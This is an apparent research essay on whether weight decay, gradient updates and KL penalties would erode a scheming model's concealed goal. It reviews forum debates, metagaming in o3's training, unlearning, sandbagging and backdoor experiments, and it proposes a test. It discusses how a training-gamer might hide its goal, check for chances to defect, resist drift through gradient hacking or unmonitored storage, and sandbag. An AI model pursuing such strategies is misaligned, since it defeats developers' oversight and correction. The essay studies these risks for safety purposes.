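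Reasoning about rewards also increased in a model that nobody had given a hidden goal. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI researchers Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied part of the reinforcement learning that produced o3. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario the model is in. Before any safety training, metagaming became more common in tests of both alignment and engineering ability. In one environment, it increased while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

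These results suggest that the gradient strengthens the parts of the network that carry out the inference and some kinds of check. They provide little evidence about long-term goals, since a model can think about graders without having such a goal.

Metagaming is much rarer in ordinary use. The OpenAI researchers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal coding conversations and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT responses. If a goal mattered in only 0.01% of training episodes, the ratio in the earlier batch of 1,000 would be about 0.003, barely enough to withstand decay.

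### Goals in written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. A goal can influence that reasoning only if the model states it or at least recalls it. The text from one episode doesn't carry over to the next, so the model has to use its weights to recall the goal again in every episode where its reasoning depends on it. If recall fails and the model scores worse as a result, the weights used for recall receive a gradient.

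Writing the goal down also makes its content part of the output, but this doesn't necessarily protect it. Suppose that 90% of a model's reasoning texts mention paperclips, 10% mention staples, and all of them earn the same reward. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, each paperclip text shifts the model's preference toward paperclips by 0.1 units, and each staple text shifts it toward staples by 0.9. The average shift is

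$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0$$

If decay lowered the share of paperclip texts to 80%, the average shift would still be zero, and nothing would restore the original share. But if the model were then fine-tuned on saved reasoning texts, 90% of which mention paperclips, the gradient would push the share back toward 90%. Developers who train a model on an earlier version's reasoning could therefore preserve a goal's content by accident, although they could also discover the goal by reading the texts.

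A model may also stop writing the goal down while still using it. In an environment that tests whether a model will falsify records, the OpenAI researchers found metagaming in 54.9% of samples from late in o3's reinforcement learning and in 2.7% of samples from the released model. Misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for better reasons or had just stopped verbalizing its metagaming. In another environment, which had an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%.

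*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives another reason not to take written reasoning at face value. Metagaming rose between an earlier and a later checkpoint from o3's training, but the visible signs of reward-seeking did not clearly increase. The paper's preferred explanation is that reward-seeking did increase and metagaming distorted the signs. A chain of thought that never mentions a goal is therefore weak evidence that the goal is unused.

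### Whether a check for defection can avoid decay

The check and the plan look like better candidates for decay, since a training-gamer never defects in training. In the forum post *Training Trace Priors*, Adam Jermyn similarly argues that a deceptive model needs machinery that specifies when and how it defects, and that this machinery is never active in training. He therefore proposes penalizing models for parts that they rarely or never use in training. A follow-up post, *Training Trace Priors and Speed Priors*, describes the simplest case as a logic gate that outputs False throughout training and True in deployment.

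A commenter suggested that ordinary weight decay might already do part of this job, since it shrinks weights the model doesn't use. Jermyn objected that a model could easily avoid this by using every weight in some way. The commenter replied that weights that don't help with the training task would still shrink to zero. They were more worried about a deceptive circuit that does help with the task, if training can't find a harmless alternative nearby.

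Jermyn then suggested that the check for deployment might run in a different part of the network depending on the input. It would never return "yes" in training, but every part of the network that it used would also do other work. The commenter replied that weight decay should then shrink the weights that determine where the check runs. They also asked what would lead training to build so many scattered checks, since the extra weights would increase the penalty.

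Jermyn answered that this could happen without the model trying to hide anything. Suppose the model has learned to work like an interpreter, a program that runs other programs line by line, and consists of many identical units that each run one line. If an earlier loop takes longer on some inputs, the check runs on a later unit. Ordinary tasks keep all the units in use.

This answer shows how the machinery that runs a check could avoid decay, but the instruction to perform the check also has to be stored somewhere. Suppose particular weights store "if nobody is watching, defect". Nothing in training depends on what comes after the condition, so weight decay may erase the second half of the instruction even though the machinery survives.

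Another commenter questioned whether defection needs its own mechanism. A model trained only on sums of single-digit numbers in ascending order, such as 3 + 7, might use the same algorithm to correctly answer 10 + 2. Similarly, a model's ordinary methods could produce defection in a new situation.

In the sales experiment, for example, the model recommended the cheaper plan when it believed that nobody was monitoring the session, as its ordinary helpfulness would lead it to do. It needed extra reasoning only to comply with the rule. Weight decay had no separate defection circuit to erode, and after reinforcement learning the model still largely recommended the cheaper plan when it believed it was unmonitored, even though no training episode had called for this.

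### What decay could remove from the defection machinery

Weight decay could still remove a specialized check or plan, such as a memorized phrase that triggers defection or a stored list of steps for escaping. These parts of a training-gamer come closest to the definition of unused, and they resemble the extra computation that Redwood Research expects to atrophy.

The gradient may also erode the check. If the model mistakes a training episode for a real chance to defect, it loses reward, so training makes the check less likely to give a positive result. Training never penalises the model for missing a real chance, because it contains none. The check could become better at distinguishing training episodes from real chances, or it could stop giving positive results at all. Decay would favour the second outcome to the extent that making the distinction requires weights with no other use.

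However, capable models may not need to store much of this machinery. Ordinary tasks also use the skills needed to notice that nobody is watching or to plan a sequence of actions on a computer, so the relevant weights stay in use. A model that lost its check and its plan but kept its goal could use those skills to work out both again.

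## Whether weight decay swaps a goal for a cheaper one with the same behaviour

Weight decay can replace a concealed goal only if smaller weights can encode another goal that also makes the model seek reward, and if training can reach that goal without losing reward on the way.

### From paperclips to staples

Ngo makes the argument briefly in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, a collection of notes on the AI Alignment Forum. He imagines a training-gamer that wants paperclips, where a desire for staples would cause the same good behaviour and the weights could represent it more simply. He expects regularization to move the weights slowly from the paperclip goal to the staple goal.

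Ngo then suggests an even simpler change, in which training removes the hidden goal and makes high reward the terminal goal. The model already reasons from its hidden goal to "I should get high reward", and from there to good behaviour, so its behaviour would stay the same. Ngo concludes that a misaligned model could plausibly become aligned if it has to pretend for long enough, and he adds that this sometimes happens to people. If the reward differs from what the developers want, he expects the model to maximize reward instead of becoming aligned.

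Ngo's argument resembles Katja Grace's idea, as Carlsmith reports it, that a schemer's goal can "float around" because its content no longer affects the model's score. Carlsmith thinks training could also turn a schemer into a model that wants reward for its own sake, but that a change from one scheming goal to another seems especially easy. Ngo adds that the goal moves toward whatever the weights can represent most simply, while Grace's idea doesn't imply any particular direction.

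Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, replied that this seemed "totally non-obvious" to him and probably false. Ngo answered that when two models perform equally well, he generally expects the weights to drift toward the simpler one.

### The same pressure on good goals

Another forum writer reached a similar conclusion from the cleanup phase of grokking, when the memorizing circuit fades. If weight decay simplifies whatever it can without raising the loss, a deceptive model should expect its goal to shift, and so should an aligned model. Weight decay would push the aligned model toward a simple proxy for its good goal unless it noticed the problem immediately and helped the developers freeze the relevant weights, which the writer thought would be extremely hard.

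The same pressure might therefore make a misaligned model aligned, as Ngo suggests, or an aligned model misaligned, as in the earlier example of an honest model whose only goal becomes pleasing the rater. Both models might also end up with the same goal, such as getting reward, if that goal needs the smallest weights.

Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, explore a broader hypothesis that doesn't depend on weight decay. They suggest that if developers keep using the same unreliable measures to select modifications for alignment, an aligned system will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, though they don't think this always happens.

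### Small weights and simple goals

A simple goal is usually one with a short description, but weight decay penalizes the sum of squared weights, which can be small even when the description is long. A weight of 0.5000317 takes more digits to write down than a weight of 0.5, but the penalty is almost the same. A hundred weights of 0.05 take much longer to list than a single weight of 1, but the penalty is smaller because their squares add up to 0.25 instead of 1.

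The difference matters for goals that point to concepts the model already has. Suppose the model represents each concept by some internal activity, and a goal is a weight that turns this activity into motivation. If the activity has strength $a$, a motivation of 1 requires a weight of $1/a$, with a square of

$$\frac{1}{a^2}$$

If the concept of paperclips has strength 1 and the concept of staples has strength 2, the weights are 1 and 0.5, and their squares are 1 and 0.25. The staples goal therefore has the smaller weight decay penalty because the model represents staples more strongly, not because they are a simpler idea than paperclips.

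A complicated goal can require only small weights. A model trained on human writing and human feedback might represent "what this person would approve of" very strongly, because it uses that concept all the time. A goal of human approval might then take smaller weights than a goal about staples, even though staples are much easier to define.

The grokking experiments are limited evidence that solutions with small weight norms tend to be simple, because on very small datasets memorization required smaller weights than the general method did.

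### Whether wanting reward is cheaper

The first commenter to object to Ngo's note, whom another commenter calls Johannes, asked why the reward function would be the simplest goal. Describing it in full would probably take more weights than describing a simple misaligned goal. The model could store a pointer to the reward function instead, but it isn't clear that the pointer would be simpler than the misaligned goal.

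Johannes granted that the pointer would be simple if the network already represented the reward function in its weights, but any fixed representation would probably be imperfect. A deceptive model with enough time and memory could do better by working out what the graders reward in each new task. A model that wants reward for its own sake could do this too, but only if its goal pointed to whatever the graders reward rather than to a fixed list of rewarded behaviours.

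The commenter SoerenMind questioned whether there was anything for weight decay to remove. A model that plans well doesn't need to store "I should get high reward", because it can infer this from its hidden goal. Training would then have to replace the hidden goal with a goal of high reward, which might need larger weights. Whether the change makes the weights smaller therefore depends on how the model comes to seek reward.

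| How the model arrives at "I should get high reward" | Stored before the change | Stored after the change | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| It infers this each time | Pointer to paperclips | Pointer to reward | Only if the pointer to reward is cheaper |
| It has stored the conclusion | Pointer to paperclips and pointer to reward | Pointer to reward | The whole pointer to paperclips |

Ngo's argument works best if the model has stored the conclusion. Carlsmith notes that a stored conclusion may take up the same kind of space as a goal. He adds that once the conclusion drives good behaviour, training might fix it in place and remove the goals that led to it.

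In a separate note, Ngo argues that reward is a hard goal to learn because it is abstract and not closely related to what a model observes directly. Paul Christiano disagreed, replying that reward is one more kind of training data and that some methods explicitly train a model to predict it. Ajeya Cotra also disagreed, and thought there was about a 50% chance that models would care about some version of reward. This disagreement matters less for a training-gamer, which already aims at reward and so must have a usable concept of it.

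Ngo concedes that an aligned goal is somewhat more complex than reward-seeking if the reward sometimes differs from what the developers want. He also considers a model that develops two separate drives, one to get high reward and one to behave well. When the drives conflicted, the model's behaviour would depend on how it reconciled them.

### Goals built from concepts the model already has

SoerenMind also suggested that almost any goal might add very little to a model's weights, because pretrained models already represent all sorts of concepts from which a goal could be built, and regularization doesn't seem to remove them in practice. Such a goal might therefore be stable. Even if it did drift, it would stop at the simplest goal available, and deceptive behaviour would preserve that goal from then on.

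To estimate how many parameters such a goal needs, Carlsmith assumes that representing a concept like honesty, or pointing to it, takes at most a million parameters in a trillion-parameter model, or 0.0001% of the total. He thinks the benefit of a simpler goal is small and possibly negligible once a model has a sophisticated picture of the world.

Ngo found SoerenMind's suggestion plausible but gave two replies. He imagined a model that, at the start of each of a million episodes, recalls its misaligned goal, decides to behave as if it were aligned, and then acts perfectly. He argued that even a small complexity penalty would add up over many updates, and that the model could have used the time spent on this reasoning for something else.

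### The cost of extra reasoning

Carlsmith examines in more detail the extra time that scheming takes. A schemer has to decide to game its training and check for chances to defect. It may also try to undermine its developers early, for example by hiding flaws in code, which takes further reasoning to avoid getting caught.

Carlsmith estimates how much computation a network would use to decide to game training. He considers a network that can carry out at most 10,000 sequential steps on each input. If the decision takes ten steps and the network does nothing else useful during them, it uses about 0.1% of the available computation. A simpler goal would save at most 0.0001% of the parameters, so he guesses that the extra reasoning matters more than the simplicity of the goal.

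The comparison is rough because percentages of computation and of parameters are in different units. Carlsmith also notes that a model might do the reasoning in parallel with other work, or remember its conclusion. He thinks both effects could easily be smaller than those of ordinary choices, such as how much room the model has to write out its reasoning or when training stops.

Carlsmith also offers a more speculative argument, to which he gives little weight. He compares two equally clever people who stack bricks for a million years. One loves the work, and the other wants to spend the wages on making paperclips. Carlsmith expects the one who loves the work to do it better. Similarly, a model whose tastes and habits all concern the task might outperform one that works toward a distant goal.

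Weight decay doesn't create this pressure against extra reasoning, because the weights have the same norm whether the network uses them once or ten times. If the extra reasoning lowers the reward, the pressure comes mainly from the gradient, so it can act even during reinforcement learning, when weight decay has almost no effect.

The extra time that scheming takes also can't explain a shift from a paperclip goal to a staple goal, since both require the same scheming. It could only favour models that don't need to scheme, such as those whose goal is reward or good behaviour for its own sake.

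In another note in the collection, Ngo gives two reasons to doubt such arguments. A model that has worked out a deceptive strategy a few times would presumably remember it, so the time spent working it out would be spread over the whole of training. This weakens his own reply about the time spent in each episode. He also argues that a rule such as "when you see X, start the takeover" would be a tiny part of everything the model knows, so regularization could hardly remove it without removing most of the model's knowledge.

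The second reason is less convincing for weight decay. When decay erodes knowledge that training uses, the gradient restores it, but the gradient does not restore a rule that has its own weights and never affects the output in training.

### Models that foresee the drift

Carlsmith describes a loop that could arise when a model expects training to change its goal. Suppose a model with a paperclip goal expects training to replace it with a staple goal. The model gains little by gaming its training, so it stops. But a model with the staple goal would also expect training to change its goal, so it would stop too. It would then earn no extra reward, and training would not move toward it. That would make the paperclip goal safe, so the original model would have reason to game its training again.

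Carlsmith doesn't try to resolve the loop. He points out that all these models are in much the same position, so gaming training probably protects all of their goals or none. He guesses that a model that foresaw the change from paperclips to staples would not game its training, unless models with different goals found a way to cooperate.

A model might still game its training despite expecting its goal to drift, if the alternatives are worse. In Carlsmith's example of the altruist who stacks bricks, someone already trapped in the desert might expect to lose much of their altruism by stacking, but still stack if a failed escape would lead the machine to change them even more. The speed of the drift also matters. A model that started gaming during reinforcement learning and knew the usual settings would expect weight decay to change its goal very little.

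The forum writer who drew on grokking suggested that a model worried about drift might do better by trading with humans and helping them oversee it than by waiting to betray them. The writer later noted that if the model could write to unmonitored storage, it might instead record its goal there and consult the record later, although it would still need to want to follow the recorded goal.

Turner questioned whether a model has to seek high reward to protect its goal. In PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, the updates depend on how much better an action turned out than a value estimate predicted. A model that likes seeing dogs could keep seeing them about as often as before, so that its results matched the estimate and training changed it little. Ngo replied that this depends on where the estimate comes from. An estimate from a separate model would probably reflect that the first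 model could do better. The strategy Turner described also offers no direct protection against weight decay, which shrinks the weights even when the results match the estimate.

The remaining option is gradient hacking, in which a model deliberately influences how training changes it. One version is the check described earlier, which makes the model perform badly if its goal has changed. Carlsmith doubts that this would work, and adds that the model would need to observe its own goal and commit to the policy.

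A check for changes to the goal doesn't affect the model's behaviour while the goal stays the same. If the check has its own weights, weight decay can therefore weaken it first and the goal afterwards.

### Whether a path connects the goals

A model whose goal is a mix of paperclips and staples is unlikely to perform worse than a model with only one of those goals, because both have the same reason to do well in training.

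The path from paperclips to reward also looks smooth. Halfway along it, the model would pursue reward partly for its own sake and partly as a means to paperclips, and both reasons would lead it to score well. The path to alignment is harder because an aligned model scores lower than a reward-seeking one wherever the reward differs from what the developers want, so the gradient would oppose the last part of the change.

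Training may also reinforce a goal that the model pursues openly. If a model wants apples and receives reward when it gets them, each success strengthens the desire for apples in particular. A concealed goal lacks this protection because the model receives the same reward whatever the goal is.

All this assumes that the model can mix goals by adjusting a few pointers. If each goal has its own circuit with more than two weights in series, a new goal's circuit may have to start with weights near zero. As in the earlier calculation about competing circuits, decay can then shrink the new circuit before it becomes useful, even if it would eventually have a smaller weight norm than the old one.

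### How far and how fast a goal would drift

The example with paperclips and staples shows what happens when there is a smooth path. The concepts have strengths 1 and 2, and the weights $p$ and $s$ turn them into motivation. Training keeps the total motivation at 1, so

$$p + 2s = 1$$

The model starts with $p = 1$ and $s = 0$. With plain gradient descent and weak decay, the goal changes as follows.

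| Half-lives of decay | Motivation from paperclips | Motivation from staples | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 0.40 |
| 2 | 40% | 60% | 0.25 |
| 3 | 30% | 70% | 0.21 |
| Many | 20% | 80% | 0.20 |

The paperclip goal never disappears, even though a pure staple goal has only a quarter of its sum of squares. This is because a mixture of the two has a smaller sum of squares than either pure goal. Under AdamW the two weights become equal, so the final mixture would be one third paperclips and two thirds staples.

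A model with mixed motives can still act on only one of them. If paperclips and staples take the same resources to make, a model that maximizes their combined value would make only staples once staples made up more than half of its motivation. In the table, this happens after about 1.4 half-lives.

If each goal works through two weights in series, the cheaper goal eventually takes over completely, but the process can be much slower. Let $\delta$ be the fractional difference between the outputs that the two goals produce from the same sum of squared weights. With plain gradient descent and a small $\delta$, the ratio $R$ of the cheaper goal's output to the other's changes at a rate of about

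$$\frac{d \ln R}{dt} \approx 2\eta\lambda\delta$$

For the cheaper goal to go from 1% of the output to 99%, $\ln R$ has to rise by about 9.2, which takes around $6.6/\delta$ half-lives. That is about 66 half-lives for a 10% difference and about 660 for a 1% difference. Even OLMoE's pretraining lasted only about 38 half-lives.

Ngo is therefore right that small penalties can add up, but a million episodes may be far too few. If each step uses 1,000 episodes, a million episodes take only 1,000 steps. With a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and a decay coefficient of 0.1, weight decay removes about 0.01% of an unused weight in that time. In the example with one weight per goal, more than 99.99% of the motivation would still come from paperclips. At a pretraining learning rate of $3\times10^{-4}$, the figure would be about 98%.

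A goal could still change quickly during reinforcement learning, because updates for other tasks also alter the weights that store it. Those updates need not lead toward the goal that can be stored with the smallest weights, so such a change would be closer to Grace's floating than to Ngo's drift.

The replacement argument thus shows that weight decay pushes toward smaller weights, but not how fast a goal will change or which goal will result. The same pressure could turn a desire for paperclips into a desire for staples, reward or human approval, or leave a mixture of them, depending on how strongly the model represents each concept and which paths training can take from one goal to another.

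## Experiments that shrink weights while holding behaviour fixed

The most direct test of the shrinkage argument would be to shrink a model's weights while keeping its behaviour the same, then measure how much of something hidden in the model remains. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment close to this, but with a hidden ability rather than a hidden goal.

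Unlearning aims to remove an ability, such as knowledge useful for building weapons, from a trained model. Most methods train the model to stop showing the ability. A few steps of further training usually bring it back, so much of it must still be in the weights.

### Matching outputs without shrinking

Lee and colleagues first tested whether perfect outputs would be enough. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's output probabilities on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically.

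Next they trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, at ten learning rates, and recorded the best result at each point. The bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the oracle learned it. A model trained from random weights to match the oracle was about as slow as the oracle. The pattern was the same in a 300-million-parameter model, where the unwanted ability was multiplication and division and the wanted one was addition and subtraction.

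The language experiment used weight decay with a coefficient of 0.1 while training the bilingual model to match the oracle. The learning rate fell from $4\times10^{-4}$ to $4\times10^{-5}$ during this stage. If every training sequence was full length, the stage took about 1,500 steps, in which an unused weight would lose only about 3% of its value. The half-life formula therefore predicts that most of the hidden Korean would survive, so the result is weak evidence about longer runs. The arithmetic experiment used no weight decay.

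### Shrinking the weights and repairing the model

The main method, called UNDO, adds a step that damages the weights. It starts from a model in which ordinary unlearning has already suppressed the ability. In the language task, 100 steps of unlearning raised the loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, which is about what a model would get by giving every token the same probability. The loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. UNDO then changes all the weights at once:

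$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, and $N$ is random noise the size of a new network's starting weights. $\alpha$ sets how far the weights shrink, and $\beta$ scales the noise. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 0.05 becomes 0.02 plus 0.06 times a random value from $N$.

Finally, the damaged model learns to reproduce the suppressed model's outputs, a process called distillation. Distillation stops when the model has regained 95% of the suppressed model's performance on the wanted task, or after one pass through the pretraining data.

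Lee and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.8. They measured robustness on a scale where 0 is the suppressed model without any damage and 1 is a model that never saw the unwanted data. In the language task, robustness rose roughly in proportion to $\alpha$, and even a value of 0.2 noticeably slowed relearning. In the arithmetic task, values below about 0.55 helped little. The amount of noise mattered much less than $\alpha$, which suggests that most of the gain in robustness comes from shrinking the weights.

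More shrinkage also requires more distillation to restore the model's behaviour. At $\alpha = 0.6$, distillation used about 35% of the pretraining data in the language task and 20% in arithmetic. At its strongest, UNDO produced a model as robust as one trained from scratch without the unwanted data, using 60–80% of the compute.

One commenter on *distillation robustifies unlearning*, a forum post about the paper, called these results underwhelming because reaching a robustness of 0.5 takes about 30% of the compute of training from scratch. The commenter had hoped for nearly full robustness at 1%. The researchers replied that developers might have faster distillation methods, and agreed that aiming the damage at the relevant weights was promising. One of them expected this targeting to be harder for something like deception, which draws on several skills, than for a single fact.

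Lee and colleagues also tested pure shrinkage ($\beta = 0$) on Gemma-2-2B, a released model with about 2 billion parameters. The unwanted ability was answering questions about hazardous biology or hacking. Setting $\alpha = 0.25$ made this ability harder to restore in every configuration they tried, but the model also did worse on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test.

| Shrinkage $\alpha$ | MMLU score after repair |
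|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 |

Guessing would score 0.25. Lee and colleagues blame the short repair, which used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the number used in Gemma's pretraining. On this model, some methods that use less compute did at least as well as UNDO at balancing removal of the unwanted ability against keeping the rest.

### How far this resembles weight decay

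Multiplying every weight by $1-\alpha$ shrinks an unused weight as much as many steps of weight decay would. The next table gives the equivalent number of training steps for each $\alpha$, with a decay coefficient of 0.1.

| $\alpha$ | Unused weight left | Half-lives | Steps at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-4}$ | Steps at $10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 0.3 | 7,400 | 2.2 million |
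| 0.25 | 75% | 0.4 | 9,600 | 2.9 million |
| 0.6 | 40% | 1.3 | 31,000 | 9.2 million |
| 0.8 | 20% | 2.3 | 54,000 | 16 million |

All these amounts of shrinkage are much smaller than in a long pretraining run but far larger than in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining settings, for example, would shrink an unused weight to 1.1% of its original size.

In the simplest case, shrinking the weights at once and shrinking them gradually lead to the same result. The earlier network outputs $w_1 + w_2$, and suppose its target is 2 and its weights are (2, 0). Halving both weights gives (1, 0), and plain gradient descent then brings the output back to 2 by adding 0.5 to each, giving (1.5, 0.5). One half-life of gradual decay, with the gradient correcting the output throughout, also gives (1.5, 0.5).

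Larger networks are not linear, so gradual decay and a single large shrinkage can affect them differently. Under gradual decay, the active circuits keep working, so each correction is tiny. Shrinking the weights by 60% at once breaks those circuits, and the network has to relearn much of what it does. This relearning may overwrite dormant circuits that gradual decay would only have weakened.

In the two small tasks, the repair also trains against the hidden ability, because its data include Korean text or multiplication problems and its targets are the suppressed model's uninformative answers. But in the shrinkage argument, training neither reinforces nor opposes the concealed goal. The Gemma experiment is closer to that situation, because its repair used general web text, encyclopedia articles and chat data.

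The repair also gets longer as $\alpha$ rises, so some of the extra robustness may come from longer training. The bilingual model that matched the oracle is a partial control, because it went through a full pass of distillation with no shrinking. It still relearned Korean quickly, so longer training alone is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

The results support a limited version of the shrinkage argument. Reducing all the weights by half or more, while training restores the visible behaviour, can remove much of an ability that the behaviour doesn't need. The results don't show that a goal would fade in the same way, because a goal may need far fewer weights than a language, and some of those weights may help produce the good behaviour. In the forum discussion, one of the researchers was unsure whether distillation would reliably pass on a property such as scheming.

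### Damage without repair

Damaging the weights without the repair step can bring back a hidden ability. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) studied models that deliberately do badly on tests. They added random noise to the weights at 101 levels, from none to enough to make the output incoherent, and compared the best score with the score before any noise.

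Two of the models were password-locked, meaning fine-tuning had taught them to perform poorly unless the prompt contained a password. Without the password, noise raised one model's best score on hazardous-knowledge questions to 3.1 times its starting value, and the other's best score on school mathematics to 5 times, though the second figure has a large margin of error. With the password, the same noise improved the scores by 1% at most. The noise probably disrupted whatever made the models underperform before it destroyed the ability itself.

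Lee and colleagues did something similar to unlearned models. Some of their attacks shrank the weights by 5% and added a little noise before relearning, and one rival unlearning method was much more vulnerable to these than to their other attacks.

In a training-gamer, the machinery that conceals the goal could likewise be more fragile than the goal. But this machinery affects behaviour in training, so the gradient would restore it if weight decay weakened it. Tice and colleagues did no training after adding the noise, so their results apply to a damaged model, not to one that keeps training while its weights decay.

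### Planted triggers and hidden objectives

No published experiment appears to vary the weight decay coefficient on a model with a concealed goal. In the closest experiment, Bordt and colleagues varied weight decay and found that memorized test questions faded faster than the cumulative decay predicted.

Research on backdoors, which are planted responses to a secret trigger, has varied how many of a model's original weights are kept. *Fine-mixing* (2022) keeps a chosen share of a backdoored language model's weights, replaces the rest with weights from the clean pretrained model, and then fine-tunes the mixture. Keeping about 30% disabled the trigger while preserving accuracy on ordinary inputs. When the discarded weights were set to zero instead, less than 20% had to be kept to disable the trigger. Both methods remove some weights completely and leave others at full size, whereas weight decay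 shrinks them all.

*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on clean data tends to leave a model in a region of weight space where the backdoor trigger still works, even when the defender uses all the clean data available. A backdoor could therefore survive long enough for an experimenter to test whether weight decay affects it.

The methods researchers use to plant bad behaviour in language models involve very little weight decay. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) trained models to exploit flaws in their reward, using low-rank fine-tuning with AdamW on about 1,000 examples. Training made five passes with a batch size of 1 or 2, which is at most 5,000 steps, and the learning rate peaked at $10^{-4}$. Even a weight decay coefficient of 0.1 would then shrink an unused weight by only about 2.5%. If such a model keeps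 its planted behaviour, that is no evidence that the behaviour would withstand decay.

### A direct test of the shrinkage argument

A direct test would plant a concealed goal and then vary only the decay. It could proceed as follows:

1. Train a small language model to pursue a goal when it sees an opportunity and to behave as its developers want otherwise. Save a copy.
2. Continue training on inputs without opportunities, with the saved copy's own output probabilities as the targets.
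3. Repeat the second stage with different decay coefficients, keeping the learning rate, data and number of steps the same.
4. Measure how strongly each resulting model still pursues the goal.

With these targets, the gradient is zero at the first step because the model already matches its copy. Later gradients arise only because weight decay or rounding errors have changed the model. The next table gives the predictions for 50,000 steps at a constant learning rate of $10^{-4}$.

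| Decay coefficient | Unused weight left | Signal left after five unused matrices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 99.5% | 98% |
| 0.01 | 95% | 78% |
| 0.1 | 61% | 8% |
| 1 | 0.7% | almost none |

The measure of the goal's strength should be continuous, because the model could keep taking every opportunity to serve the goal while the goal weakens. A better measure than the share of opportunities taken is the difference in log probability between the answer that serves the goal and the answer the developers want, relative to the same difference in a model without the goal.

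The shrinkage argument would gain support if the goal kept its strength without weight decay and weakened as the decay coefficient rose, roughly as in one of the two right-hand columns or somewhere between them. Slow relearning of the goal in the most heavily decayed models would support it further, because a goal that returns after a few training steps was still largely in the weights.

If the goal stayed strong at a coefficient of 1, where an unused weight keeps less than 1% of its value, that would count against the argument, because it would mean that a gradient maintains the goal, which premise 3 denies. If the goal weakened and then levelled off, that would suggest it shares some of its weights with active circuits. If it weakened equally in every run, including the one without decay, something other than decay would be responsible. The test should also check for new goals, because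 a model that stopped pursuing paperclips and started pursuing staples would support the replacement argument instead.

### Controls for noise, new data and shared weights

Training on new data can erase planted behaviour even without weight decay. In the discussion under *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, a researcher reports on a model trained to believe that Ed Sheeran had won an Olympic gold medal. Generic fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset of instructions and answers reduced the measured belief from 77% to 29%. Using the model's own outputs as targets should reduce this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because AdamW turns very small gradients into steps of normal size, which can accumulate as noise. The run without decay would show how much this noise changes the goal.

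Comparing two runs with equal cumulative decay would help separate the causes further. A coefficient of 1 for 5,000 steps and a coefficient of 0.1 for 50,000 steps both leave 61% of an unused weight. If the goal is weaker after the longer run, the additional updates have probably overwritten it. If it is weaker after the shorter run, a faint gradient may be maintaining it in the longer run, where each step applies less decay. The gradient must be ten times as consistent to maintain a weight at a coefficient of 1 as at 0.1, so a goal that fades at 1 might persist indefinitely at 0.1.

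A goal that the model never uses could survive because it shares weights with active circuits. To detect this, the experimenters could plant an arbitrary response to a nonsense phrase that the continued training never calls for. If the response fades and the goal does not, the goal is probably in use. If both survive, overlap with active circuits is the more likely reason. Tokens that never occur in the training text could be used to check the formula, as long as the model's input embeddings are separate from its output embeddings and are subject to decay.

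How the experimenters plant the goal may also affect the answer. *TARE* (2026) applied the same fine-tuning to image models with backdoors from two different sources. Afterwards, the triggers still worked 1.5% of the time on average in models from one source and 36.9% in models from the other. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a similar finding by Szablewski and colleagues, that interpretability results on models with planted behaviour depend strongly and unpredictably on the training recipe. The experimenters would therefore need to plant the goal in several ways.

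*TARE* also recommends comparing the model with a twin that never had the backdoor but goes through the same treatment. A twin would help to interpret the relearning speeds here. Han and colleagues found that stronger decay in pretraining makes later learning easier, so a heavily decayed model might acquire the goal quickly even if no trace of it remained. For a fair comparison, the twin should be trained with the same decay coefficient.

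A further control should show that the training leaves some other ability intact. Evan Hubinger's *Sticky goals* (2022) proposed a related experiment, which would train a Minecraft agent to build houses from diamonds, then train it only to collect diamonds, and test whether it still builds houses when it gets the chance. One commenter wanted evidence that some other ability survives the same training, since otherwise the loss of the goal might only mean that nothing survives. In the decay test, that ability could be an unrelated skill that the model uses during the continued training.

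Researchers would not have to build every model from scratch, because Anthropic has released a version of Llama 3.3 70B with a hidden objective, along with its training data. The objective is to get high scores from the reward models that rate its answers. As a quick first experiment, researchers could apply UNDO's pure shrinkage to such a model, repair it on inputs that don't reveal the objective, and compare it with a copy that was not shrunk but had the same amount of training. This would take far fewer steps than the full test, but sudden shrinkage could destroy an objective that gradual decay would leave in place.

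## KL penalties toward a reference model and decay toward the pretrained weights

Premise 4 of the shrinkage argument is that nothing else holds a concealed goal's weights in place. Two additions to training might make this premise false. The first is a KL penalty, which keeps a model's outputs close to those of a reference model, usually a copy saved before reinforcement learning. The second is to make weights decay toward their pretrained values instead of toward zero.

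### The objective and its optimum

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a model $\pi$ and a reference model $\pi_0$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

where $x$ runs over possible outputs. It is zero only if the two models give every output the same probability. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analyse the usual objective, which is the expected reward minus a multiple of this divergence:

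$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

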